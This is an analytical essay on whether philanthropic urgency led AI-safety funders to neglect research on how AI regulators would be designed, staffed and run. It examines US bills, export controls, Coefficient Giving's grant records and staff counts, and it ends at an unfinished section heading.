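# Whether urgency crowded out research on how AI regulators would actually function

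## The claim and what would show it to be true

Since about 2015, a handful of philanthropic funders who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have paid for much of the work to shape public policy on it. One criticism is that these funders felt time was short, so they paid for people in government posts, advocacy and policy proposals, and neglected slower research on how to build an AI regulator, staff it and make it enforce its rules. The criticism depends on the difference between passing a rule and operating one, which a single hypothetical rule is enough to illustrate.

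### What a one-line rule leaves open

Suppose a legislature enacts one duty: "no frontier model may be released without a permit." Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the first task, and the easy one, is to specify which models the duty covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

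Someone then has to decide on each application, whether a minister, a career official or an independent board. Without a deadline, a developer cannot know whether an answer will take two weeks or two years, or whether silence counts as consent. The evidence might come from the developer's own tests or the government's, and the inspectors might be civil servants or private firms. Engineers who can judge such evidence could also earn an AI company's salary, so the quality of inspection may depend on civil-service pay. There has to be a penalty for releasing a model without a permit, and a fine that is small relative to the model's revenue will not deter developers. A developer whose application fails will probably go to court, where the judge might reassess the technical evidence or consider only whether the agency followed its procedures and gave reasons. Someone must also decide whether the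 model stays off the market during the case.

Legislators often leave blanks like these, and someone has to know how to fill them. US statutes often set broad mandates and leave the technical detail to agencies, as the AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* explains. Most agencies then fill in the detail under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to take public comments on draft rules and lets courts review the result.

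The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026, is very like the invented rule and would require approval before the release of an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ on who would carry out inspections. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two would rely on independent verification organisations. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

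The executive branch did not wait for any of them. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce applied export controls to two models from the AI company Anthropic, which forced both out of public access. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after official clearance in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement as licensing without explicit authority from Congress, under a framework that the White House has declined to publish. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but members of both parties raised similar concerns. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reports that two Democratic and two Republican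 members of the House asked the Commerce Secretary for the department's legal authorities, technical evaluations and review process. It also quotes their request for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, reports that five Democratic senators pressed the administration again in August on its opaque standards. The lawmakers' questions are close to the ones that the one-line permit rule leaves open.

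### Regulator research and the work it competes with

Regulator research means research on how a regulator works in practice: its legal form and powers, procedures, enforcement, staffing and technical capacity. Technical capacity means the skilled staff, computing power, access and tools that let a regulator check what companies tell it.

Older fields already have much of the method for such research. Administrative law governs what agencies may do, how they must decide and how courts review them, so a specialist in it could work out whether a missed deadline amounts to a permit. Public administration studies how governments organise, staff, fund and manage their agencies, which includes the pay scale and the inspectors. Regulatory science develops the tests, measures and standards of evidence that a regulator needs to judge a product, and this is where AI is weakest. In *Legal Infrastructure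 for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) compares AI with medicines. Drug developers can draw on established science about which risks to test for and how to analyse a clinical trial, whereas red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI model to find its faults, is still largely ad hoc, and its methods change with each generation of models.

The criticism sets regulator research against three other uses of the same money.

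Placement is funding that trains people and puts them into government offices, legislatures or think tanks. American law lets outside bodies, often universities or foundations, pay for people who become full-time federal employees. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk on the government institutes that test AI models, a Stanford academic describes time spent on loan to the US government.

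Advocacy is work to persuade officials or the public to adopt a policy. Proposal writing is drafting policies, from a one-page recommendation to a full model bill. Proposal writing comes closest to regulator research, because a model bill may contain a deadline, a penalty and a pay clause, but regulator research also tests whether those provisions would work. A drafter can write "within 90 days" in a minute, but finding out whether forty inspectors could examine a frontier model in that time might take a year of interviews and trial runs.

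### The funders and their reasons for speed

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and whose biggest funding partner is the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that philanthropic money for AI safety is concentrated in these two organisations and that other donors could correct their blind spots. It names Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as independent sources of funds and advice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, most of it held up by a shortage of people who can vet projects. A few grantmakers therefore have a lot of influence over which kinds of policy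 work exist.

Many of those grantmakers hold short timelines: they expect AI with enormous social effects within a few years. That makes slow research less valuable to them. A study of inspection regimes might take a year to fund, two years to carry out and another year to reach an official. If the decisive events happen in year three, the study will be too late to influence them, whereas someone who joins a ministry this autumn could be drafting the rule by spring. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in 2026, gives shorter timelines as the first reason for larger and faster grants, and reports that one institute was approved 12 days after the first conversation. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, from a smaller grantmaker, likewise calls for money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure".

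Politics can be a separate reason for haste. A policy window is a short period in which a law that is normally out of reach can pass. Climate philanthropy uses the same idea. *This Moment in Climate Action* describes how the COVID-19 pandemic opened a window in the United States by bringing urgency and room for public spending to a climate cause that had already built its coalition. A funder can believe in a window without believing in short timelines, since elections and scandals open and close windows regardless of how fast AI develops. Either belief favours work that will be ready in time for a vote.

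Neither belief entails neglecting regulators, though. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build capacity early because transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years. If governments wait until risks and benefits are unmistakable, they write, the "decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed." On that view, a hurried funder has more reason to commission research on regulators now, because it takes so long. Showing that a funder was in a hurry is therefore not enough to support the claim. The hurry must also have caused the funder to neglect this research.

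### Four things the critic has to show

Crowding out, in the strict sense, means that one kind of work displaces another that would otherwise have been done. A falling share of the budget does not establish this. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on AI policy, including $1 million on regulator research, and five years later spends $100 million, including $3 million on regulator research. The share has dropped from 10% to 3%, but spending on regulator research has tripled. Whether anything was crowded out depends on what the funder would have spent on that research had it been less rushed, which its accounts do not show. Displacement can also happen through people, as when a doctoral student in administrative law leaves a thesis to work in a senator's office.

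The criticism then comes apart into four claims, each of which could fail on its own:

1. The funders gave regulator research little.
2. Urgency was the reason.
3. Without the urgency, someone would have done the research.
4. Its absence did harm.

Grant records, staff counts and lists of publications can help test the first claim, provided that whoever counts checks what the work covers and not just how it is labelled. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from 2020, classes work on how AI may develop and which policy goals would do good as research, so a research grant may contain nothing about regulators. Other work is harder to classify. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, from the think tank IAPS, compares American agencies partly by counting the restrictive terms in their regulations, and offers the results as suggestions for case studies that others might carry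 out. A strict critic would not call that regulator research, so a count that depends on such cases should not carry much weight.

The best evidence for the second claim is what funders wrote when they made the grants. Coefficient Giving was frank about urgency in its 2026 statement, but that cannot explain a decision made in 2018, and its spending totals for AI cover technical safety, security and field-building rather than policy. Other possible explanations include a shortage of grantmakers and a lack of applicants with a background in public administration. The most interesting is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. In 2020 Open Philanthropy did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or raise it by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards. It illustrated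 the effect of sign uncertainty with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect, for an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm reduces the expected value to 40 − 20 = 20. This halves the grant's expected value without any change in timelines, so a funder in that position might hold back from work on regulators even if it expected to have decades.

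The third claim is counterfactual, so the evidence for it can only be indirect. A rejected application with "too slow" in the reviewer's notes would be strong evidence, as would a run of researchers who dropped the subject when a placement came along. If foundations with no view on timelines also ignored AI regulators, that would count against the critic. There may also have been few AI regulators to study. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, of which only nine are dedicated AI regulators. But four in five of the institutions that govern it are older than their AI mandate. A researcher in 2018 could have studied how a medicines agency or a financial supervisor takes on an unfamiliar technology, so the shortage of AI regulators explains only part of any gap in the research.

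Harm is the hardest part to prove. The critic must find a regulator that failed because it lacked an answer that research could have supplied in time. Failures with other causes, such as a parliament refusing the budget or a minister preferring not to enforce the law, do not count. The causes can be hard to separate, as with the American export controls. The standards behind them were opaque, and better regulatory science might have supplied clearer ones, but the White House also chose to keep its later framework secret, and more research would not have changed that. There is also no standard metric for whether an AI law makes models safer or reduces harm, as *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* points out.

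A small share of grants, if the records do show one, therefore supports the first claim and proves none of the other three.

### Who makes the claim

Critics have published parts of the claim, but nobody appears to have made all of it in print. Hadfield writes that laws to set up regulatory processes "have been largely overlooked in AI governance debates", but blames neither funders nor urgency. *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024), a catalogue of governance practices, says that earlier overviews rarely went into practical detail. *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* argues that attention and funding go overwhelmingly to technical work and pass over law, politics and social studies. But its complaint is about the imbalance between technical and non-technical work, which more placement or more advocacy would partly address. The claim that urgency caused the neglect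 is the critic's own addition and needs separate evidence.

The funders could reply that the research could wait, because the details of a regulator are best worked out once a law exists, or that it happened anyway, with their money or someone else's. Both sides can cite *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, because it is plainly research on implementation but came out a year after the law passed. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, has also written a report on bringing technical talent into government and advised the European Parliament on building up the European AI Office.

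The opposite complaint is that funders paid for too much research and too little persuasion. *The invisible side of AI governance* makes a version of this, arguing that the AI safety community is "probably overinvesting in intellectual production" and undervalues quiet work inside the executive branch. Both complaints could be true, since a field could easily produce many papers and still have very few on how a regulator works.

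## What the funders said they wanted and where the grants went

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has publicly explained its AI policy grants several times since 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy. It first attributed its choices about what to fund to uncertainty and a shortage of staff. It emphasized urgency only in 2025 and 2026, after it had made many of the grants that outsiders can now inspect.

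### Reasons for holding back in 2020

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance grants, opened the funder's first detailed account of them with a success from another field. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and then stayed to draft a bill with their staff. Nunn later recalled building a consensus among senators within three to four weeks. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

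Open Philanthropy offered this only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve. But the foundations' part was quick, consisting of a report, a briefing and a bill. The government then ran the programme for two decades, and the critic accuses funders of neglecting the equivalent stage for AI.

For AI, Muehlhauser saw no bill that was so clearly worth backing, and he gave sign uncertainty as a main reason. In his calculation, a 20% chance of harm halves a grant's expected value. If a $1 million grant would otherwise yield 40 units, that raises the cost per unit from $25,000 to $50,000. Open Philanthropy aimed for a minimum return on its money, so a rise of that size could rule out a grant. If the most it would pay was $30,000 per unit, even a 7% chance of harm would be enough, because the expected yield would fall to 40 − (0.07 × 100) = 33 units, at just over $30,000 each.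 Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in technical work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

It is less clear that uncertainty about whether regulation would help or harm justified holding back from research on regulators. Such research could have made agencies better at enforcing harmful rules as well as good ones, but it could also have reduced the uncertainty. For instance, whether tighter rules would favour AI development in less careful states depends partly on how long approvals take and how predictably an agency enforces its rules, both of which researchers can study. Open Philanthropy did put research first among its priorities, but not research of this kind.

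Staff time was another limit. Muehlhauser wrote that annual spending varied greatly, depending on how much time his colleagues had for the area and which opportunities they happened to find. The attached list of 37 grants fits that description, with two in 2019 and 17 in 2020. He estimated that 22 of the 37 went almost entirely to AI governance. At least nine of those 22 went to security or foreign-policy organisations, such as the Center for a New American Security and RAND, and one went to a law school.

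Legal scholarship was already scarce on the list when the funder felt no great urgency. Muehlhauser was writing about AI systems that would arrive "in the coming decades". If research on how regulators would function was scarce too, urgency is a poor explanation for the shortage in the first five years.

### Twelve ideas and an open call

By April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Muehlhauser (2023) was ready to name some goals in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He presented them as personal opinions and disclosed an unpaid seat on the board of Anthropic. Two of the ideas were to require licences for assembling large clusters of advanced chips and for developing frontier models. Others included safety tests with some independent auditing, incident reporting, clearer liability and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

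Muehlhauser knew of nobody who had worked out any of the 12 ideas in enough detail to implement immediately, although experts had begun to draft the details of most. This is strong evidence of a gap, because he was in charge of the largest funder's governance grants and was writing eight years after that funder entered the field. None of the 12 ideas was to create or staff a regulator, although someone would have to issue the proposed licences and Muehlhauser suggested that a "regulatory body" could hold incident reports in confidence.

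The post is weaker evidence that urgency was the cause. Muehlhauser called the risk of an existential catastrophe "plausible and urgent" and noted that the political landscape can shift suddenly. But he said he published the post because many people had been asking him for policy ideas, and he asked readers with relevant skills or money to help develop or advocate for those ideas.

In 2024 the funder asked for that help more formally. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* invited applications in six areas:

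- technical AI governance, such as methods for testing models or monitoring chips
- policy development
- policies for frontier AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis of AI risks and timelines

Research on regulators was eligible under at least two of these areas, so a specialist in administrative law could have applied to study permit deadlines. The policy area covered proposals worked out "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers". The law area included finding concrete legal tools to put broad governance ideas into practice. Applicants could also propose historical case studies of how people had managed other dangerous technologies, or argue that a policy would be unworkable.

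The grant terms did not rule out slow work either. A first grant would typically run for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and could be renewed. The funder wrote that AI could cause catastrophic harm "soon", but gave the next 15 years as an example of soon, which is long enough for a four-year study.

However, Open Philanthropy's seven examples of research that such grants could fund covered trends in computing, dangerous capabilities, chips, tort law and the regulation of frontier AI, and none was chiefly about running an agency. Its eight examples of training included fellowships in Washington and Brussels. The funder also preferred applicants with ties to established research institutions, and advised that familiarity with its outlook on AI would improve their chances. A public administration department that had never worked on AI would have had to infer that its subject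 was wanted.

The call closed on 25 January 2026 because of limited staff capacity, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. The funder expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing, but wanted more of its staff looking for critical gaps themselves and fewer reading applications. This change could help or hurt research on regulators. Grantmakers who recognise the gap can now commission work to fill it, but scholars they don't know have one fewer way to seek funding.

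The funder's staff have also said publicly that they often decline work they consider important because another donor is better placed to support it, and that some policy groups outside the United States are better off with local money. These reasons may explain gaps in advocacy, but they do little to explain a gap in regulator research, since an American foundation can pay for a study of inspection regimes as easily as anyone.

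### When urgency became a stated reason

The funder had written about the need for speed before the call closed. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger, its chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen, who oversees its work on catastrophic risks, divided the funder's work into three pillars: visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and the capacity to respond. Under capacity, they argued that society must build new fields of science and practice rapidly because it has to meet the challenges of AI "on a deadline". Their main example was programmes that prepare people for jobs in government, non-profits and AI companies.

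This is the closest the funder has come to giving urgency as a reason for placement. But Berger and Oehlsen also recalled that the funder had supported talent pipelines from the start, alongside academic research and new institutions, because it did not know which interventions would help. Placement suits an uncertain funder, since people trained now can choose between policies later, and it also suits one in a hurry. The move to faster timelines therefore gave the funder a second reason to support work it was already funding.

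In March 2026, Berger acknowledged more directly in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much more accurately than he had. In recent months, the funder's leaders had paid closer attention to the possibility of short timelines and were looking for changes across the portfolio that would let them act with greater urgency. Technical safety grants had more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly because of a quicker approval process. Berger also attributed the growth to more capable models, which had made safety experiments more tractable and left money and talent as the main limits. He gave no comparable figure for policy.

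The letter describes a trade-off that could crowd out regulator research. Grantmaker time is scarce, and helping to create a new organisation at first takes far more of it per dollar than renewing a grant to an existing one. If nobody has yet built a centre for the study of AI regulators, funding one means finding a founder, a host and a plan. The more pressed for time a funder feels, the harder those hours are to spare. This is an inference from how Coefficient Giving describes its work, as it has not published a case in which it dropped such a project. However, Berger expected some teams to put their effort into new organisations in 2026, even if total AI giving grew more slowly as a result.

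Coefficient Giving argued outright for faster grants in September, but it maintained that most of its work would be worth doing even under long timelines and that staff time was still its main constraint.

The most telling documents on policy are about hiring. In July 2026 Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, took charge of Coefficient Giving's US policy work. Watney wrote in Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) that AI would require capable institutions, "many of which don't exist yet", and that philanthropy should make sure there are well-vetted ideas "on the shelf" and thoughtful people in the room. Those ideas could include designs for a regulator.

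The job notice for the new team suggests a narrower focus. In *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving asked for grantmakers with depth in at least one of three areas: technical knowledge of AI, a talent for founding policy organisations, or an understanding of coalitions and political economy. It did not list experience of running or studying an agency. Each new grantmaker would probably direct tens of millions of dollars a year, so what they know how to look for will affect what gets funded.

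Smaller funders have described a policy window. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, has a section headed "The window is closing". Astralis offered about $10 million in all and promised final decisions within eight weeks.

### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. For the other large funders, public statements and grant records support only rough estimates, which cover all kinds of AI safety work.

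| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Some grants never become public, and the rows may overlap because donors can give to the same project through one another. Coefficient Giving's public grants in the area for 2025 add up to about $400 million rather than $351 million, because the larger total covers a wider set of programmes.

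None of these totals separates policy research from technical research. The largest recent awards were for technical work. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy. The tripling of the total is therefore almost no evidence about funding for research on regulators, which has to be traced through individual grants.

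### What 22 grants were for

The sample below contains 22 grants from Open Philanthropy or its main partner, Good Ventures, worth $52.2 million together. Most date from around 2024 and 2025 and come from Open Philanthropy's published listings. The rest are older grants, some of them included because they looked likely to involve law or regulation. The rule for sorting them has four parts:

1. A grant qualifies if its title, stated purpose or recipient concerns AI policy, law, governance or advocacy. Technical safety research, general benchmarks and forecasts of AI progress do not qualify.
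2. The stated purpose decides the category. If there are two purposes, the title decides.
3. A grant counts as regulator research only if its description mentions how regulators work or what existing ones can teach.
4. General support for an organisation or programme counts as unclear, as does a title that does not show what the money bought.

| Category | Grants | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
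| Placement | Training for Good's EU fellowship; GovAI field-building; Legal Priorities Project fellowship; Wilson Center training; Wilson Center seminars | 5 | $1.67m | 3.2% |
| Advocacy | Global Shield; Good Ancestors | 2 | $2.90m | 5.6% |
| Proposal writing | Tony Blair Institute | 1 | $0.64m | 1.2% |
| Regulator research | University of Pennsylvania | 1 | $0.11m | 0.2% |
| Other research | UCLA; University of Illinois; Oxford's Blavatnik School; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 4 | $2.45m | 4.7% |
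| Unclear | Horizon Institute; IAPS; RAND; Oxford AI Governance Initiative; Center for Responsible Innovation; GovAI; Center for AI Safety; SeedAI; Institute for Security and Technology | 9 | $44.45m | 85.1% |

One grant met the test for regulator research. Longterm Wiki's *University of Pennsylvania — AI Governance Roundtables*, a database entry that copies the funder's grant description, lists $110,000 over two years from September 2023. The grant funded expert discussions, led by Peter Conti-Brown, about which lessons from financial regulation might apply to AI governance. Even counting this grant as regulator research is generous, because roundtables are a modest form of research.

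Two other grants could also be counted in this category. One gave the University of Illinois $615,000 for work on zero-knowledge proofs in AI audits. These are cryptographic methods that let a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the model, and a regulator might well use them.

Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a grant of $1,536,222 in May 2017 for work led by two law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re. They planned to hire two fellows for three years to do academic research, publish papers and hold meetings on the governance of advanced AI. The description does not mention regulators, so the rule keeps the grant under other research. Counting both grants as regulator research raises that category from 0.2% of the sample to 4.3%.

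The dates give the critic some support. The UCLA grant, made when the funder was relatively unhurried, paid for three years of academic work at a law school. The two small law-related grants from 2023 paid for roundtables and a summer fellowship. This is what one would expect if urgency had crowded out slow research, but three grants are far too few to establish a trend, and by then the funder also had more places to spend its money.

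Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship* describes a fellowship at the Legal Priorities Project, now LawAI, that received $75,000 in August 2023. The fellows worked on projects about law and advanced AI, so some of them may have done research on regulators even though the grant is labeled as placement funding. The grant is only one payment, not a measure of LawAI's total support.

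The Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, presents a different difficulty in classifying grants. It received $291,214 to pilot a training programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*, and $400,000 for AI policy seminars. The seminar grant counts as placement because of the funder's stated purpose. Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series* reports that the funder hoped to find and empower influential experts, and called this a key part of its AI policy strategy. Another coder could reasonably classify the seminars as advocacy.

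General support blurs the result far more than these borderline cases do. Among grants in the unclear row with amounts published to the dollar, the largest was $11,510,081 over two years to IAPS, the think tank. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* describes it as general support for an organisation focused on policy and standards, computing and international governance. Open Philanthropy reported that RAND received a $6 million gift to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who assigned it to the Technology and Security Policy Center. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, received $2,995,207 in general support in February 2025. It also received $441,613 for field-building, but Longterm Wiki shows that it intended to use that money for research as well as a talent pipeline.

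Open Philanthropy described the Center for Responsible Innovation's work as issue promotion, policy research and development, and educational programming, so the Center's $3 million could have gone to almost anything in the table.

If one dollar in ten of the unclear money, excluding the Horizon Institute, paid for regulator research, that would be about $3.3 million, or 30 times the amount in the regulator research row. The grant descriptions don't show whether the true share is a tenth, a half or nothing. The think tanks' publications, which the next section covers, are a better guide.

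The portfolio's apparent priorities depend heavily on how one grant to the Horizon Institute for Public Service is classified. The institute's well-known purpose is to run fellowships that place people with technical expertise in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Granted AI, which compiles tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 under "general support". The rule therefore puts the grant in the unclear row, although most of the money presumably went to placement. Moving it would raise placement from 3.2% of the sample to about 26%.

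Horizon's later income is even harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both organisations run donor-advised funds, which hold money for donors and pass it on at their request, so the filings do not identify the donors. The listed purpose of the larger payment is "health".

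The sample is also small and not random. Longterm Wiki lists 2,625 grants by the funder across all its causes, so other grants for regulator research may well exist. However, older law grants were included deliberately, which should raise the share of regulator research, and restoring the forecasting grants would only increase the total for other research. Grants also don't show what a funder does with its own staff. Coefficient Giving's job notice *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* sought someone to contribute to the funder's own US policy engagement and advocacy.

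In these records, the funder rarely described a grant as being for research on how regulators work, which supports a limited version of the critic's first claim. The records cannot show how much of that research grantees carried out. There is also little evidence here that money for advocacy took its place, since the two grants labelled as advocacy make up less than 6% of the sample. Some researchers and advocates complain that research staff far outnumber advocates, which would be odd if advocacy had displaced research in general.

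### Whether placement builds the regulator

A defender of the funders can accept all of this and still reject the charge of neglect. A regulator needs people who understand frontier AI, and placement programs supply them. Some former trainees now work inside the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. On this view, a fellowship builds technical capacity and produces results sooner than a journal article would.

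The funder's record partly supports the reply. In 2019 it made a first grant of $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving says alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. That claim does not separate companies from government, though, and MATS began as a way to prepare software engineers for safety careers. Its record is better evidence that training programmes can supply testers than that they can supply people who know how to run an agency.

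Staffing is part of the problem. An agency that receives a 300-page safety report needs someone who can spot a test the developer left out, and administrative law can't supply that skill. People inside an agency may also learn things that outside researchers couldn't, such as which information requests companies resist.

But setting a permit deadline or a fine, or knowing what evidence would survive a challenge in court, takes different expertise from evaluating a model. The answers also have to be written into a statute or a procedure before an inspector can use them. Where no regulator exists yet, as in the United States, a fellow in a congressional office can help write the law but cannot gain experience of enforcing it. What fellows learn may also reach fewer agencies than a published study of inspections, which can help agencies in 20 countries, because a former inspector usually works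 for one employer at a time.

An agency that relies on staff whose salaries come from outside has not solved the pay problem that made recruitment hard. Fellowships also end, and a fellow who then takes a permanent government post adds much more lasting capacity than one who leaves for an AI company after a year. Records of how long fellows stay in government, and which jobs they do there, would be a better test of this reply than the number of people placed.

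## Staff counts and the complaint that there was too much research

Jason Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers working on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The much-repeated count suggests that funders had not deprived research of money to pay for advocacy. Green-Lowe, the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in the seven-post series that funders had paid for too much research, and that good ideas went unused because so few people were taking them to Congress.

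### How he counted

Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and classified most people by job title. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group, and communications directors and government relations staff in the other. He divided managers and support staff according to the work of the people around them. He often made a snap judgment from a short biography about whether someone worked on AI governance at all, and the whole list took him a few hours.

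He left out government employees, because they are not supposed to campaign for policies. He also left out professors with no tie to a research institute or advocacy group, technical safety researchers, institutes based in the UK, and groups that mainly recruit people, raise money or run conferences. He did not count the ten staff of his own Center, who he expected would soon need other jobs.

Most of these choices change the ratio, but researchers still clearly outnumber advocates. Counting all ten of the Center's staff as advocates would lower the ratio to 202.5 ÷ 65.75, or about 3.1. Adding the 64 researchers at three UK organisations that Green-Lowe named would instead raise it to about 4.8. He also allowed for researchers who do some lobbying. If 200 of them spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, the field has roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates,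 or 2.8 to 1. For the true ratio to be one to one, he would have to have counted about 73 advocates as researchers.

An error of that size is possible, since a policy analyst at a think tank may spend much of the week briefing congressional staff. Outsiders can't easily check, because Green-Lowe has not published the list. Many groups in the field prefer to look like mainstream think tanks, and he thought naming them would start a second argument. He offered to show the list to people he trusted who had a specific concern. He also had an interest in the result, since most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund the Center and his series opened with an appeal for money.

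Later writers have repeated the figure more than they have tested it. The head of a European think tank cited the 3.6-to-1 ratio in a mid-2026 essay on political will and concluded that only about a fifth of the roughly 500 people in non-technical AI safety organisations do advocacy. But if there are 3.6 researchers for every advocate, advocates make up 22% of the two groups combined, so the "fifth" is Green-Lowe's American ratio applied to a worldwide total. A former employee of the Center guessed that five to one was more realistic but offered no new count.

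The count is also out of date. In July 2026 Leicht, who writes on AI policy, said in *The Flood* that he expected employees of AI companies to put large sums into politics once their companies went public. By then a candidate who championed AI safety had lost a New York congressional primary despite $19 million spent in support. Leicht still saw only a handful of advocacy organisations able to receive such money, so funding for advocacy could increase greatly without organisations employing many more advocates.

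Even taken at face value, the ratio contradicts only part of the original criticism. The criticism was that placement, advocacy and proposal writing crowded out research on regulators, and Green-Lowe counted only advocacy separately. His count excludes fellows whom a foundation places in a Senate office, because they are government employees, but counts fellows placed in think tanks as researchers. Someone who mainly drafts model bills probably has a researcher's title too. The research count of 202.5 could therefore include a great deal of proposal writing and hardly any research on regulators.

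### A ladder of distance from effect

Green-Lowe objected to the kind of research as well as the amount. He ranked governance work by how many steps separate it from changing the incentives of AI companies. The last column of the table below applies his ranking to regulator research, which he did not discuss as a category.

| Steps away | Kind of work | Examples | Where regulator research fits |
|---|---|---|---|
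| 0 | Government | Passing a law, enforcing it, judging a case | The regulator's own work |
| 1 | Politics | Meeting officials, open letters, lawsuits | None |
| 2 | Drafting | Bills, regulations, standards, surveys of existing law | Writing the procedure for a permit application |
| 3 | Commentary | Criticising a proposal or estimating its effects | Testing whether forty inspectors could meet a 90-day deadline |
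| 4 | Theorising | Forecasts, overviews of risk, general frameworks | Comparing how older agencies took on new technologies |

He wanted most of the field to work in politics and perhaps 10% or 20% to work on drafting. Because there were so few advocates, he doubted that anyone should be writing commentary full-time.

His reason was the ratio of researchers to advocates. A surveyor is useful to a building crew of 1,000, but having one in a crew of two wastes half the workforce. In a simple model, the field's influence is A × (1 + kR), where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and k is the boost each researcher gives every advocate. One more advocate adds 1 + kR, while one more researcher adds kA. With R at 202.5 and A at 55.75, the extra advocate adds more however large k is.

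The conclusion assumes that research has value only through advocates. That is fair for a paper meant to support a bill, but a poor assumption about research for a regulator that already exists. A study of inspections can go straight to the inspectors without an advocate, sponsor or vote in between, so enacting a law moves such work from three steps away to one. Green-Lowe was writing about Washington when very few laws required anything of AI developers, and his ladder measures how far work is from getting such a law passed.

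It also gives a low rating to some of the research that the original critic wants. One of Green-Lowe's examples of theorising is a paper on who should develop which tests for AI models. The paper compares four ways to develop the tests and proposes criteria for choosing between them. He found it reasonable but too far from action, because it did not recommend what any particular politician should do. But the question is practical for an agency that has to decide whether to trust a company's own tests, and it belongs to regulatory science.

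### Why funders might prefer research

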